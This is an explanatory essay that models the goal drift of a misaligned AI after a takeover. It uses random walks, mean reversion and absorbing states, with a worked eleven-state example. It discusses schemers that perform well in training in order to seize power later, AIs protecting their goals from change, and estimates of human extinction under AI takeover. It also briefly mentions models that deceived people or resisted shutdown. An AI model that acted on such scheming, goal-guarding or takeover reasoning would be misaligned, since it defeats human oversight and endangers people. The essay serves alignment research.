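# Random-walk, mean-reverting and absorbing-state models of AI goal drift

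## What it means to model an AI's changing goals

Goal drift is change in what an AI system pursues. It can happen while developers train the system, while people use it, when the system rewrites itself, or when it builds the systems that replace it. Most of the literature concerns an AI that starts out with the goals its developers wanted and then loses them. A case that gets less attention is a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, that has already taken power and whose goals keep changing. Random-walk, mean-reverting and absorbing-state models are also relevant to whether those goals could ever become ones that humans can live with.

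An AI in that position would have a reason to stop the changes. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, borrows an example from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro: an agent that loves books would go to great lengths to stop an arsonist from altering it to enjoy burning them, because it would then destroy what it now wants to keep. But *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Forethought's analysis of how stable values could become after artificial general intelligence (AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human), gives two reasons why goals might drift anyway. A system that acts in the world has to learn new facts and revise its habits of thought, and if its values consist partly of those habits, learning may shift them. Goals also refer to concepts, whose meaning can change as the system's picture of the world improves. Forethought thinks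 such drift could be exceptionally rare but can't rule it out.

### Goal drift in the wide and the narrow sense

Researchers who test today's language models use the term more narrowly. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, mean by it that an agent's behaviour departs from the objective in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives it. They put language models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio, told them to maximise profit, and fed them news and messages that pushed them towards low-emission stocks instead. Their score for drift at time t is

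GD(t) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

where S is the money in stocks that serve the instructed goal, M the money in stocks that work against it, and T the total budget. An agent with 70 percent of its budget in the first kind of stock and 30 percent in the second scores 0.3. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the present portfolio, so an agent that strays can get back to zero. Menon and colleagues chose it over a cumulative score for that reason, and the choice matters for any question about goals coming back.

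*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) narrows the term further to cases where a temporary subgoal takes over from the overall task. A typical example is a checking agent that keeps rejecting answers that are already good enough.

Both definitions concern behavior within a task. Behavior is imperfect evidence of goals. Several of the AI systems that Menon and colleagues tested seemed to identify the right goal but still failed to pursue it. The mathematical models of long-run drift describe whatever produces that behavior.

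### Goals as places, changes as steps

Goal space is the set of all goals a system could have, together with a measure of how far apart any two of them are. A modeller who assumes that goals move a little at a time has to specify that measure, because the same change can be small by one measure and large by another. For example, suppose an agent that values books stores its goal as a score that rises with the number of books. Flipping the sign of the score is a tiny change in the code, but it would lead the agent to destroy books instead of preserving them.

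*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* argues that very little determines where in this space a powerful AI begins. It reasons that a capable system will earn maximum reward in training whatever its goals are, because otherwise training would change it, so training doesn't determine the content of those goals. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal discuss a related "counting argument", which says that far more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. They know of no test of its empirical claims, and they say the misbehaviour seen in models so far looks more like characters from the training text, or habits that training rewarded, than like goals a model arrived at by chance.

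The human-compatible region is the part of goal space in which a powerful AI would let humans survive and keep a worthwhile life. It could be larger than the set of goals anyone would call friendly. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI might accept that if it cared about humans very slightly, or if it expected another party, such as an alien civilisation, to reward it. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least such a small motive at perhaps 85 percent, and the chance that it exists and also suffices at around 70 percent. It could fail to suffice if the AI is impatient, if several AIs are racing one another, or if very small priorities never get attention.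 A reader who replied to the post would not go above 10 to 15 percent for AIs caring even a little. Both sides are guessing, and their disagreement shows how little anyone knows about the size of the region or where an AI would start in relation to it.

A goal does not fall inside the region as defined here just because an AI pursuing it would let people survive. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a very small motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter.

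A step is one change of goals. In a human life, it might be a religious conversion, a new job or just another year of age, depending on how finely the life is divided. For an AI, it might be a single training update. Accumulated context, the record of a task so far, can also produce a step. In the stock-trading simulation, some models that kept to the profit goal on their own inherited the drift when Menon and colleagues had them continue a run that a weaker model had begun. Self-modification is another source, and Tomasik points out that software allows much larger and faster changes than a human brain does. Goals can also change when AIs help build their successors, which they already do. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, cites Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research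 and development in August 2026, though it didn't work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured. Competition differs from these sources because it can change which goals are in power without any single system changing its own, if AIs with certain goals gain resources faster than others.

### The Markov assumption

The simplest versions of all three models are Markov processes, which are random processes whose next step depends only on the present state. Snakes and ladders is an example, because a counter's next position depends only on its current square and the roll of the die. Drawing cards without returning them to the deck is also a Markov process if the state includes every card drawn so far, but not if it includes only the last card, because the earlier cards also affect the odds of the next draw.

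For AI systems, too, the state needs to include more than the goal. In the experiments with inherited drift, the same model with the same instructions behaved differently depending on the history in its context, so the goal alone did not determine what it did next, though the goal and context together might. Clymer and colleagues also use a richer state in their simulated population of AI agents, where each agent has its own probability of drifting and its own detectability, in addition to being aligned or not. Adding these variables greatly increases the number of possible states and makes the probabilities of moving between them harder to estimate.

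Another simplification, separate from the Markov property, is that the chances of each change stay the same over time, though they may well not. Forethought describes how an institution could first secure its values for a few decades, use those decades to secure them for a few centuries, and so on. An AI that got better at protecting its goals would likewise drift less each year.

### Three questions and a deadline

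"The chance of reaching human-compatible goals" can mean at least three things:

- Does the process ever enter the human-compatible region? The probability that it does is the hitting probability.
- What share of its time does it spend there? If the process settles into a long-run pattern, the stationary distribution gives that share.
- Where does it end? This has an answer only if there are absorbing states, which the process never leaves once it has entered them.

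A commuter who changes trains at the same station every day is certain to enter it. If the change takes ten minutes, she spends 0.7 percent of her day there, and she ends the day at home. Whether she enters the station, how much time she spends there and where she ends the day are separate questions, and answering one doesn't answer the others.

For humans to survive, the AI's goals must enter the region while people are still alive and then stay there, or at least leave very rarely. Entering it once is not enough, because an AI whose goals later leave the region may kill the people it had spared. The share of time spent in the region is also a misleading measure. A process that spends a tenth of its time there does not give humans a one-in-ten chance of surviving, because they must also live through the other nine tenths, under an AI whose goals leave no room for them.

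Arguments about how drift ends often use the same calculation. If the chance of entering a stable state is p every year, the chance of having entered it within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 percent, that is 63 percent after a century and over 99 percent after five centuries. Forethought uses this reasoning to argue that societies should eventually end up in some stable state. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Tomasik quotes, applies it to self-modification. An AI that does not prove its changes correct risks an error each time, so over a billion changes it is almost certain to fail. The conclusion depends on p not shrinking too fast. If p started at 1 percent and halved every year, the chance of ever entering the state would be only about 2 percent. The formula also doesn't show whether humans would want the stable state.

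If an AI's goals become compatible with humans only after humans are extinct, the change may save no one. Greenblatt guesses that extinction is about 25 percent likely given a takeover by misaligned AI. He counts it as extinction if the takeover kills every human within 300 years, setting aside the possibility that an AI later re-creates people. He estimates that the largest part of the risk comes from industrial expansion, with smaller parts from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want humans dead. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects a sharper split, with either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, in part because humans would fight back rather than die passively as factories spread. Extinction through such a fight would presumably come early, leaving almost no time for the AI's goals to drift toward compatibility with humans.

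The 25 percent figure rests mostly on what AIs would want at the time of takeover and hardly at all on how those wants would change, so it is not a hitting probability. It does suggest a scale for the deadline in years, but time in the models is measured in steps. Over 300 years, an AI that revised its goals daily would take about 110,000 steps, while one that changed them only when it built a successor every thirty years would take ten.

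### Three models and five claims about the future

In an unbiased random walk, steps favour no direction, and goals spread out from where they began. Mean reversion adds a pull towards a fixed point, and the pull gets stronger the further goals move from that point. In an absorbing-state model, an AI that reaches certain goals keeps them. Tomasik compares a stable goal to the hole on a golf course. A ball rolling about at random may eventually drop in and stay there until an outside force knocks it out, but it may also never reach the hole.

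People who disagree about the far future often hold different models of this kind without writing them down. Forethought opens its analysis with five rival claims about what will happen to intelligent life, and each can be matched fairly well to one of these models.

| Claim | What it assumes about goals | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| A. Humanity almost certainly goes extinct within a million years | Nothing; it sets a deadline | None |
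| B. Darwinian pressure drives intelligent life towards maximal reproductive fitness | Competition pulls goals to one place | Mean reversion |
| C. Moral reflection reliably leads to one "higher" goal | Reflection pulls goals to one place | Mean reversion |
| D. What intelligent beings will choose over the next 1,000 years never becomes predictable | No pull and no resting place | Unbiased random walk |
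| E. Many features of society can become stable for millions of years or more, and early events decide which | Many possible resting places | Absorbing states |

Claims B and C have the same mathematics but very different prospects for humans, so where an attractor lies matters at least as much as whether it exists. Even C does not guarantee that humans would be safe. Forethought's example of a higher goal is the happiness of all creatures, and an AI with that goal might decide that other creatures would make better use of the space humans occupy. Claim D fits the random walk only loosely. If the steps are small, the goal a few steps from now must be close to the present one, which makes the walk quite predictable in the short run.

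Forethought defends E. It finds D unlikely but grants that one could reasonably argue for the end-points in A, B or C, because a civilisation that could become stable might still tend strongly in one direction first. It calls the decisive moment lock-in, an event after which far fewer outcomes still have a real chance. The methods of stability it describes, such as digital error correction and majority votes among copies, would work as well for a bad goal as for a good one. However, its argument is about institutions that solve alignment and set out to preserve their values, and it explicitly leaves aside whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover, so applying E to a misaligned AI is an extrapolation.

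### The eleven-state example

A toy example small enough to work out by hand makes the three models' predictions comparable. Goals are numbered 0 to 10 in a row. The AI starts at goal 3, and each step moves it one place up or down. Goal 10 is the human-compatible region, and goal 0 is a simple goal that leads the AI to protect it from change. The models share this row and starting point but differ in the chances of moving up or down and in what happens at the two ends.

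The example is only an illustration. Nobody has measured how far a misaligned AI's goals would lie from human-compatible ones. Starting at 3, nearer to the self-protecting goal, is an arbitrary choice, and so is making one goal in eleven compatible. A single row also leaves out the many directions in which real goals could differ, and one-place steps exclude sudden jumps like the book lover's conversion to arson. In every model that uses this row, goal 10 is seven places from the start, so if humans die out in fewer than seven steps, the AI cannot reach it in time, however its goals drift.

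## Unbiased random walks: goals that change in no preferred direction

An AI's goals follow an unbiased random walk if each change is independent of the earlier ones, the typical size of a change stays about the same, and no direction is more likely than another. Nothing pulls the goals back or ends the walk. If chance alone moved a misaligned AI's goals, this model would give the odds that they ever became compatible with human survival. Those odds depend heavily on how many ways goals can differ and on whether the space of possible goals has edges.

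The model represents a goal as a point with d coordinates, one for each way goals can differ. One coordinate might be the weight an AI gives to human survival, and another the weight it gives to paperclips. Each step moves the point a short distance in a random direction.

### How far the goals get

Suppose every step has length s. The squared distance between the first goal and the goal after n steps is the sum of the n squared step lengths, plus a term for each pair of steps. The term for a pair is positive if the two steps point roughly the same way and negative if they point roughly opposite ways. Because the steps are independent and favour no direction, the pair terms average out to zero, which leaves

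average squared distance = n × s²

The typical distance after n steps of length s is therefore s × √n. After a hundred steps, the goals are typically about ten step lengths from where they started, and going ten times as far takes a hundred times as many steps. Over 300 years, an AI that revised its goals daily would typically end up about 330 step lengths from where it began, while one that changed them only when it built a successor, once every thirty years, would end up about three step lengths away.

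The same calculation works for the distance to a target. If the AI's goals start at distance R from the centre of the human-compatible region, their average squared distance from it after n steps is R² + n × s². This average grows with every step, even though no direction is favoured, because a sideways step also increases the distance, and with many coordinates a random step is almost entirely sideways. In 100 dimensions, a step of length 1 typically moves the goals only about 0.1 towards or away from the centre, and about 0.995 at right angles to that direction.

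### Whether they ever arrive

In 1921 George Pólya proved that someone who wanders through an endless grid of streets, picking one of the four roads at random at every corner, is certain to return to their starting point. A random walk along a line is also certain to return. In three dimensions the chance of returning is about 34 percent, and it falls further with each added dimension.

A random walk is less likely to return to its start in higher dimensions because it has more points to spread over. After n steps in d dimensions, the walk has spread over a region roughly √n across, which contains on the order of n^(d/2) grid points. The chance that it is back at the start after n steps is therefore around 1/n^(d/2), and summing these chances over all n gives the expected number of returns. In two dimensions the sum behaves like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit, and that can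 only happen if a return is certain. In three dimensions the sum is finite, at about half a return per walk, which means many walks never return.

An AI that starts seven places below its target, on a row with no lower end, is certain to reach it but may take very long. Its chance of having arrived passes one half after a little over 100 steps, but about 6 percent of such walks have still not arrived after 10,000 steps, and the average wait is infinite.

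Human-compatible goals presumably fill a region and not a single point, so the more useful result concerns a ball. Suppose the region is a ball of radius r, and the AI starts at distance R from its centre, outside it. For Brownian motion, the continuous form of the random walk, *Brownian Hitting to Spheres* (2023) gives the chance of ever entering the ball as

(r/R)^(d−2)

when d is at least 3. The formula follows from a consistency condition. The chance of arrival from any point must equal the average of the chances from all the points that the next tiny step could lead to. It must also be 1 at the edge of the ball and fade to 0 far away, and (r/R)^(d−2) is the function that does all of this. In two dimensions no function of distance can satisfy the averaging condition and fade to 0, and arrival is certain.

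| Dimensions | Chance of arrival from twice the region's radius | Chance of arrival from 1 percent beyond its edge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 92% |
| 100 | about 3 in 10^30 | 38% |

In 100 dimensions, an AI's goals would have an even chance of reaching the region only if their starting distance from its edge were at most about 0.7 percent of its radius.

These chances assume unlimited time. *Heating up decision boundaries* (2021), which applies Brownian motion to the boundaries between a classifier's categories, points out that stopping the motion early enough can make a particle's chance of hitting even a large, nearby object arbitrarily small. There seems to be no closed formula for the chance of hitting a sphere by a set time, so a model with a deadline usually needs simulation.

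### What kind of target the region is

The exponent in the formula depends only on the number of dimensions that affect human compatibility. Suppose goals have 100 coordinates but only three affect whether humans live well. The other 97 can change freely, and the chance from twice the radius is 50 percent again. If only one or two coordinates matter, arrival is certain. Greenblatt's suggestion that a very slight concern for humans might be enough to keep them alive is quite favourable to this model, because it comes close to making survival depend on a single coordinate. However, in 100 dimensions a step of length 1 moves any one coordinate by only about 0.1, so crossing a given gap takes about a hundred times as many steps as it would on a line.

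Modeling the region as a ball is also pessimistic, because a ball requires every relevant coordinate to lie near a particular value, so too much of something takes the AI out of the region just as too little does. The region might instead set only a minimum for each of several things, such as concern for human lives and concern for human freedom. With no upper limits, an unbiased walk is certain to enter the region eventually in any number of dimensions, but the wait could still be very long. With ten such requirements, the chance that the AI meets all of them at any given late moment is about 1 in 1,000.

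Scattering a region also makes it easier to hit. *Martin Capacity for Markov Chains* cites Shizuo Kakutani's 1944 result that in three or more dimensions, Brownian motion has some chance of hitting a closed and bounded region only if the region has positive "capacity". The paper then defines a version of capacity for which the hitting probability lies between half the capacity and the whole of it. This definition considers every way of spreading a total weight of 1 over the region. For each way, it takes the weighted average, over all pairs of points x and y, of the distance from the start to y divided by the distance from x to y, raised to the power d − 2, where d is the number of dimensions. The capacity is 1 divided by the lowest such average.

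Points that are far from one another keep that average low, so a scattered region is easier to hit than a compact one of equal volume. In three dimensions, a single ball whose radius is a thousandth of its distance from the start has a 0.1 percent chance of being hit. Splitting it into a thousand smaller balls with the same total volume, spread evenly around the start at the same distance, raises the chance to about 9 percent. If many unrelated kinds of goals leave room for humans, an AI whose goals drift at random is therefore more likely to reach one of them than their total volume would suggest. This advantage shrinks quickly as the number of dimensions grows. In 100 dimensions, the same split multiplies the already tiny chance by only about 1.15.

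### If goal space has edges

All of this assumes that goals can drift arbitrarily far from where they started. In a bounded space, a walk that can get from any part to any other eventually visits every region. If each step is also as likely as its reverse, the time the walk spends in each region is, in the long run, proportional to the region's volume.

Strictly speaking, every AI has a bounded goal space, because a finite memory can hold only finitely many different goals. This makes arrival certain in theory, but it may take too long to matter. A ball with half the radius of the whole space takes up 12.5 percent of the volume in three dimensions, 0.1 percent in ten, and about 8 parts in 10^31 in a hundred. An AI that started at a random place in the 100-dimensional space and took 110,000 steps would have less than one chance in 10^25 of ever entering the ball. The bounded and unbounded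 models therefore give almost the same probability that the AI arrives in time, even though they give very different probabilities that it ever arrives.

### The eleven-state example as a random walk

The row of eleven goals is bounded and one-dimensional, which makes reaching a given goal about as easy as it can be in a random walk. The AI is equally likely to move up or down the row, and an outward move at either end leaves it where it is.

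Let D(i) be the average number of steps it takes to get from goal i to goal i + 1 for the first time. At goal 0 half of all moves point outwards and achieve nothing, so D(0) = 2. From any goal i between 1 and 9, the AI moves up at once half the time. Otherwise it drops to i − 1 and has to climb both places, so

D(i) = 1 + ½ × (D(i − 1) + D(i))

which simplifies to D(i) = D(i − 1) + 2. Each place therefore takes two steps more than the one below it. Getting from goal 3 to goal 10 takes 8 + 10 + 12 + 14 + 16 + 18 + 20 = 98 steps on average, which equals 10 × 11 − 3 × 4.

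The AI is certain to reach goal 10 eventually. About half of all walks get there within 70 steps, but 12 percent take more than 200. An AI that revised its goals daily would have a 98 percent chance of reaching goal 10 within a year. One that revised them every thirty years would have about a 2 percent chance of reaching it within 300 years, because it would take only ten steps in that time. In a longer row of 101 goals, with a start at 30 and the compatible goal at 100, the average wait rises to 9,170 steps.

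An AI that reaches goal 10 does not stay safe, because nothing in this model keeps it there. At each step it has a one-half chance of moving back down to goal 9, so each stay lasts two steps on average, and getting back from goal 9 takes another twenty. In the long run, the AI spends 2 of every 22 steps at goal 10, or 1/11 of its time, the same share as each of the other ten goals. If its goals were revised daily, the humans under it would get two good days on average and then have to survive until it returned to goal 10.

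### Whether training would leave a schemer's goals free to float

The best argument that real goals might move without a preferred direction comes from the literature on scheming. A schemer is an AI that performs well in training because it wants power later, for the sake of some goal that extends beyond the training episode. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* assumes that a wide variety of such goals would motivate the same good performance. An AI that hopes to escape and make paperclips behaves in training just like one that hopes to escape and make staples, so both get the same reward. The content of the goal then does not affect performance, so it seems free to "float around" as training adjusts the network. Carlsmith credits the point to the researcher Katja Grace, and treats it as a complication for the idea that a schemer's goals stop changing once it games its training.

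*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* argues that training doesn't determine what a capable AI wants. It gives the example of a dog that, the *New York Times* reported in 1908, had been pushing children into the Seine to earn the beefsteaks people gave it for "rescuing" them. People rewarded the rescues, so the dog could have had any motive that produced them.

Both arguments support something narrower than an unbiased walk through all of goal space. Carlsmith's floating goals have to stay in the region that motivates scheming, because an AI whose goal left that region might perform worse, and training would then tend to correct it. An AI that wants to make paperclips but is slightly fond of people could still scheme, and by Greenblatt's reasoning that fondness might keep them alive. But goals that give the AI no reason to seek power lie outside the region, and they probably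 include some of the goals most compatible with human life.

Equal reward also doesn't imply equal chances of moving in every direction. Carlsmith mentions that regularization, a part of many training procedures that favours some parameter settings regardless of performance, could influence which way the goal moves. Training could also turn the schemer into an AI that wants reward for its own sake, or one that really wants to do the task, though he thinks a change to a schemer with a different goal is especially easy. He suspects that where training leaves little slack, so that small differences in performance count, goals that keep changing would probably change a lot until they reached some especially well-rewarded form. The goals would then be moving towards an attractor, so a random walk would no longer describe them.

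The floating argument may undermine itself. If a paperclip-maker knows that training will turn it into a staple-maker whatever it does, it gains little by performing well to protect its goal. But the staple-maker would face the same problem, and if it therefore stopped gaming its training, it would not be the well-rewarded replacement that the argument depends on. The paperclip-maker might then be safe after all, and the reasoning starts again. Carlsmith doesn't try to resolve this circle in detail, but he guesses that, barring elaborate cooperation between the possible versions of the AI, an AI that expected such changes wouldn't game its training at all.

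Carlsmith's argument concerns goals floating during training under human control. After a takeover, the developers' training presumably ends, and whatever changes the AI's goals after that, such as its own learning or building successors, need not be neutral among goals in the same way. The argument therefore bears more on what goals a misaligned AI would have when it took power than on how they would change afterwards.

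### Whether the push is entropy

People who worry about aligned AIs losing their goals sometimes compare the process to rising entropy, the tendency of physical systems to move from rare arrangements to common ones. Clymer and colleagues use the example of a warm pot in a cold room. Having all the fast molecules in the pot is a specific arrangement, and random motion soon spreads the heat around. An aligned AI is also in a specific arrangement, so random changes to its parameters or memory should tend to make it no longer aligned.

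They then raise an objection to their own analogy. Under developers' supervision, an AI can't drift into just any kind of misalignment, because developers would notice most kinds and correct them. It would have to drift into misalignment that stays hidden, which is also a very specific arrangement. The analogy therefore needs some asymmetry between the two, and they break the best candidate, the counting argument, into three claims about the space of possible parameter settings:

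- Settings with hidden misalignment take up far more of it than aligned settings do.
- Paths join the two kinds of region, and performance stays good all along them.
- After many steps, an AI is more likely to be in a larger region, wherever it started.

The third claim is close to the bounded random walk's long-run result, and the second corresponds to the condition that the walk can get from any part to any other. If all three held, a misaligned AI that kept drifting would also spend little time among aligned settings, and starting out misaligned would make no long-run difference. But the claims remain untested, and Clymer and colleagues think the drift hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents. One of their reasons is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose developer did not train it to be harmless or honest. If misalignment were the default result of undirected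 change, the model should be much more likely than others to be coherently misaligned, yet its written reasoning appears mostly benign.

Entropy also came up in an online discussion of a scenario in which AIs start out almost aligned, people gradually hand them power, and the AIs' values drift until they stop listening to humans. A commenter asked why this would happen while the AIs still cared about keeping their successors aligned. In defense of the scenario, the commenter suggested that the systematic push is entropy, because if everyone starts out aligned, any random disturbance leads away from alignment.

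The same commenter thought that the strength of this answer depends on what the AIs are aligned to. There is plenty of room for subtle, gradual change if their values merely resemble human values, but much less if they aim at whatever people would endorse after long deliberation. An AI with the second kind of aim that became slightly worse at predicting human wishes could still predict that humans would want it to fix its predictions. If it picked up a small extra motive that would eventually undermine the main one, the main one would give it reason to look for the extra motive and remove it early. It might abruptly stop caring what people want, but other AIs should be able to detect such a sudden change more easily. The commenter conceded that fierce competition could tempt everyone to cut back on such checks.

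The scenario's author replied that humans have never managed to prevent drift in their own values, partly because drift looks harmless at every moment and partly because many people welcome it as moral progress. The author conceded that people would probably take more extreme measures to keep AI values fixed, but added that possible AIs differ from one another far more than humans do, so their values can change in more directions. The commenter did not see why this mattered, since designers could choose the AIs that drift least.

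I think the commenter is right about the number of directions, at least as far as the model goes.

In the formulas, d is the number of directions in which one particular AI's goals move, and it could be small even if the space of possible AIs is highly varied. The self-correction argument also applies to a misaligned AI. If its goal gives it a reason to find and remove new motives, it will remove any new concern for humans too.

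### Distance, coherence and independence

Even if every step is unbiased, the choice of distance between goals can affect whether the walk reaches its target. *On the asymptotic behavior of the hyperbolic Brownian motion* (2013) studies hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the amount of room grows exponentially with distance. Unbiased motion there has an implicit drift away from the starting region, because more of the space lies outwards than inwards. The same effect occurs in a branching road network where, at every junction, one road leads back towards the target and two lead further away. A traveller who starts seven junctions away and picks among the three roads at random has a (1/2)^7 chance, or about 0.8 percent, of ever reaching the target. On the eleven-state row, the chance from seven places away was 100 percent. The branching network is the better model if each new goal opens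 up more new goals than it leads back to.

A related difficulty is that chance acts on an AI's parameters or memory and only indirectly on its goals. Several settings may produce the same goal, and a walk that is unbiased among settings spends more time on goals that more settings produce. If one setting produced goal 10 and ten settings produced each of the other goals in the row, an unbiased walk among all 101 settings would spend about 1 percent of its time at goal 10, compared with about 9 percent for an unbiased walk among the 11 goals.

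Random changes tend to damage complex systems, so an AI whose motives changed at random might end up with a jumble of impulses that it could not pursue effectively. The floating argument avoids this problem by assuming that training preserves competence while the goal varies. This works best if the part of the network that holds the goal is separate from the part that achieves it. Carlsmith doubts that the separation is so clean. If an AI's goals are mixed up with its habits and patterns of attention, changing the goal also changes what the AI can do, and training would favor some goals over others. After a takeover, an AI would need some other way to stay competent while its goals changed. If it lost its competence, it might also lose power, which could be good for humans or could let another AI take control.

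The distance the goals travel still grows with the square root of time when the steps are correlated, as long as the influence of past steps fades. For example, if each step has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation halves with each further step, the goals travel about 1.7 times as far as in the basic model. By contrast, a steady push in one direction eventually outweighs chance, even if the push is small. Many of the usual worries about misalignment involve a push like this, as when a trading system's reward for income keeps favouring market manipulation. If a push moves the goals by 1 percent of a step length each time, it contributes one step length after 100 steps, while chance contributes ten. After 10,000 steps each has contributed 100 step lengths, and after a million the push has carried the goals ten times as far as chance has.

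## Mean reversion: goals that are pulled toward an attractor

A pull towards an attractor moves goals down when they are above the attractor and up when they are below it, whereas a steady push moves them in the same direction wherever they are. If a misaligned AI's goals had an attractor, the goals it had when it took power would soon stop mattering, and the prospects for humans would depend mostly on where the attractor was.

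### Pull against noise

The simplest model of this kind is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which two physicists used in 1930 to describe the motion of a particle in a fluid. In one dimension it is

dX = −θ(X − μ)dt + σdW

X is the position of the AI's goals, and μ is the attractor, the point they tend to return to. The equation gives the change in X over a very short time dt as the sum of a pull toward μ and some noise.

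The pull is −θ(X − μ)dt. It always points towards μ, and it is twice as strong when the goals are twice as far away. The constant θ sets its strength. Without noise, a gap of size g between the goals and the attractor would shrink to g × e^(−θt) after time t. The gap halves each time a further

half-life = ln 2 / θ ≈ 0.69 / θ

goes by. If θ is 0.01 per step, the half-life is about 69 steps, and after ten half-lives less than 0.1 percent of the original gap is left. Noise makes no difference to the average gap, because it favours neither direction.

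The noise is σdW. Here dW is a new random number at every moment, with mean 0 and variance dt, and σ sets the size of the random changes. On its own, this term is the continuous form of the unbiased random walk, so the average squared distance from the start would grow by σ² per unit of time forever. The pull stops that growth. Let V be the average squared distance from μ. In a time dt the noise adds σ²dt to V. The pull shrinks every gap by a fraction θdt, and therefore every squared gap by a fraction of about 2θdt, which takes 2θVdt away from V. The two effects balance when

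V = σ² / 2θ

After a few half-lives, the goals follow a stationary distribution, a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²/2θ. If θ is 0.01 and σ is one step length, the standard deviation of this distribution is about 7 step lengths. An unbiased walk's typical distance from its start reaches that value in 50 steps and continues to grow.

The pull also limits the effect of a steady push. In the random walk, a push of 1 percent of a step length per step eventually mattered more than chance. With θ at 0.01, the same push shifts the centre by only one step length, because at that distance the pull cancels the push. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) models the drift of AI agents as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, but its variable measures how far an agent's behaviour departs from a set of rules, not how far its goals have moved.

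### Why the attractor's position matters most

Suppose the human-compatible region consists of all goals beyond some boundary, and μ is outside it. The goals spend 2.3 percent of their time in the region if the boundary is 2 standard deviations from μ, but only 0.003 percent, about 700 times less, if it is 4 standard deviations away. Goals that start at μ take an average of about 15 half-lives to first reach the region in the first case and about 2,900 in the second. If μ is inside the region, the goals spend more than half of their time there, however strong the pull and the noise are.

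A stronger pull is good for humans only if the attractor is in the right place. Making θ four times as large halves the standard deviation, so a boundary that was 2 standard deviations from the attractor is now 4 away. If the attractor is badly placed, humans would be better off with more noise.

Even a well-placed attractor may not keep goals human-compatible when they have many dimensions. If goals have 100 coordinates that vary independently around the attractor with the same standard deviation, their typical distance from it is √100, or ten, standard deviations. If the human-compatible region is a ball around the attractor and all 100 coordinates matter, the ball needs a radius of about ten standard deviations to contain the goals even half the time.

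### The eleven-state example with a pull

In the row of eleven goals, the AI now has a 70 percent chance of moving towards the attractor at each step and a 30 percent chance of moving away. At the attractor, it is equally likely to move up or down, and the ends of the row work as before. For simplicity, the pull is equally strong everywhere instead of growing with distance.

In the long run, the AI must move from any goal to the next one up as often as it moves back. With the attractor at goal 3, this means that goal 4 gets 5/7 as much of the AI's time as goal 3, and each goal above that gets 3/7 as much as the one below it. Goal 3 gets 29.4 percent of the time, so goal 10 gets

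29.4% × 5/7 × (3/7)^6 ≈ 0.13%

The average number of steps from one goal to the next one up follows from the same reasoning as in the random walk:

D(i) = (1 + chance of moving down × D(i − 1)) / chance of moving up

Above the attractor, the chance of moving up is 0.3 and of moving down 0.7, so each further place up takes, on average, more than twice as long to reach as the one before. Getting from goal 3 to goal 10 takes about 1,900 steps on average, and about 1,100 of those are spent getting from goal 9 to goal 10.

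| Position of the attractor | Share of time at goal 10 | Average steps from goal 3 to goal 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 0 | 0.015% | about 16,100 |
| Goal 3 | 0.13% | about 1,900 |
| Goal 8 | 9.4% | about 31 |
| Goal 10 | 44% | about 17 |
| No attractor (random walk) | 9.1% | 98 |

With an attractor at goal 8, two places short of the compatible goal, the AI spends hardly more time at goal 10 than it would with no attractor, but it gets there sooner. Its chance of reaching goal 10 within the earlier deadline of ten steps is about 20 percent if the attractor is at goal 10 and about 0.1 percent if it is at goal 3, compared with 2 percent for the random walk.

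Even with the attractor at goal 10, humans aren't safe, because the AI stays there for an average of two steps and then spends an average of two and a half steps elsewhere before it returns. Widening the range of goals compatible with human life would help much more than making the AI visit goal 10 more often. If goals 6 to 10 were all compatible, the AI would spend 98 percent of its time in that range. After reaching goal 10, it would take an average of about 218 steps to leave the range, or about seven months at one revision a day.

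### Human-made text

Drawing conclusions about human survival from this model requires guessing what the attractor is. One candidate is the human writing from which language models first learn. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that these models learn what people mean by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early, before developers train them to behave that way. A system can understand honesty without caring about it, but he thinks learning the concept so early makes it more likely to shape what the system wants. Humans, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so natural selection could not have given them a desire for it as such.

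Carlsmith finds some support for this in current systems. Researchers often find representations inside them that people can recognise, though he warns that these are also the easiest to find. Simple training methods have produced fairly good behaviour that carries over to new situations. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, it has mostly been for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or staying in operation, rather than for a strange long-term goal.

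Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Carlsmith is answering, expect training to produce a mix of alien drives that happen to earn rewards. Carlsmith partly shares this worry, and thinks the motives of current models might well turn out to be quite strange if people really understood how those models make decisions. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that human values are fragile, meaning that a system that pursued a slightly wrong version of them as hard as possible would create a world humans would find almost worthless. By that reasoning, human text could be an attractor at goal 8.

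He gets around the problem by asking only that an AI refuse to seize power and follow instructions safely. Such an AI doesn't need to share human ends exactly, so its motives can be somewhat alien without causing a catastrophe. This is little help once an AI has taken power, because the motives that should have stopped it have already failed. He also allows that a flawed set of values might still leave a good world if it gave real weight to something exactly right, and this exception is more useful here. The region of values under which people survive could be larger still, if Greenblatt is right that a very slight concern for people could keep them alive.

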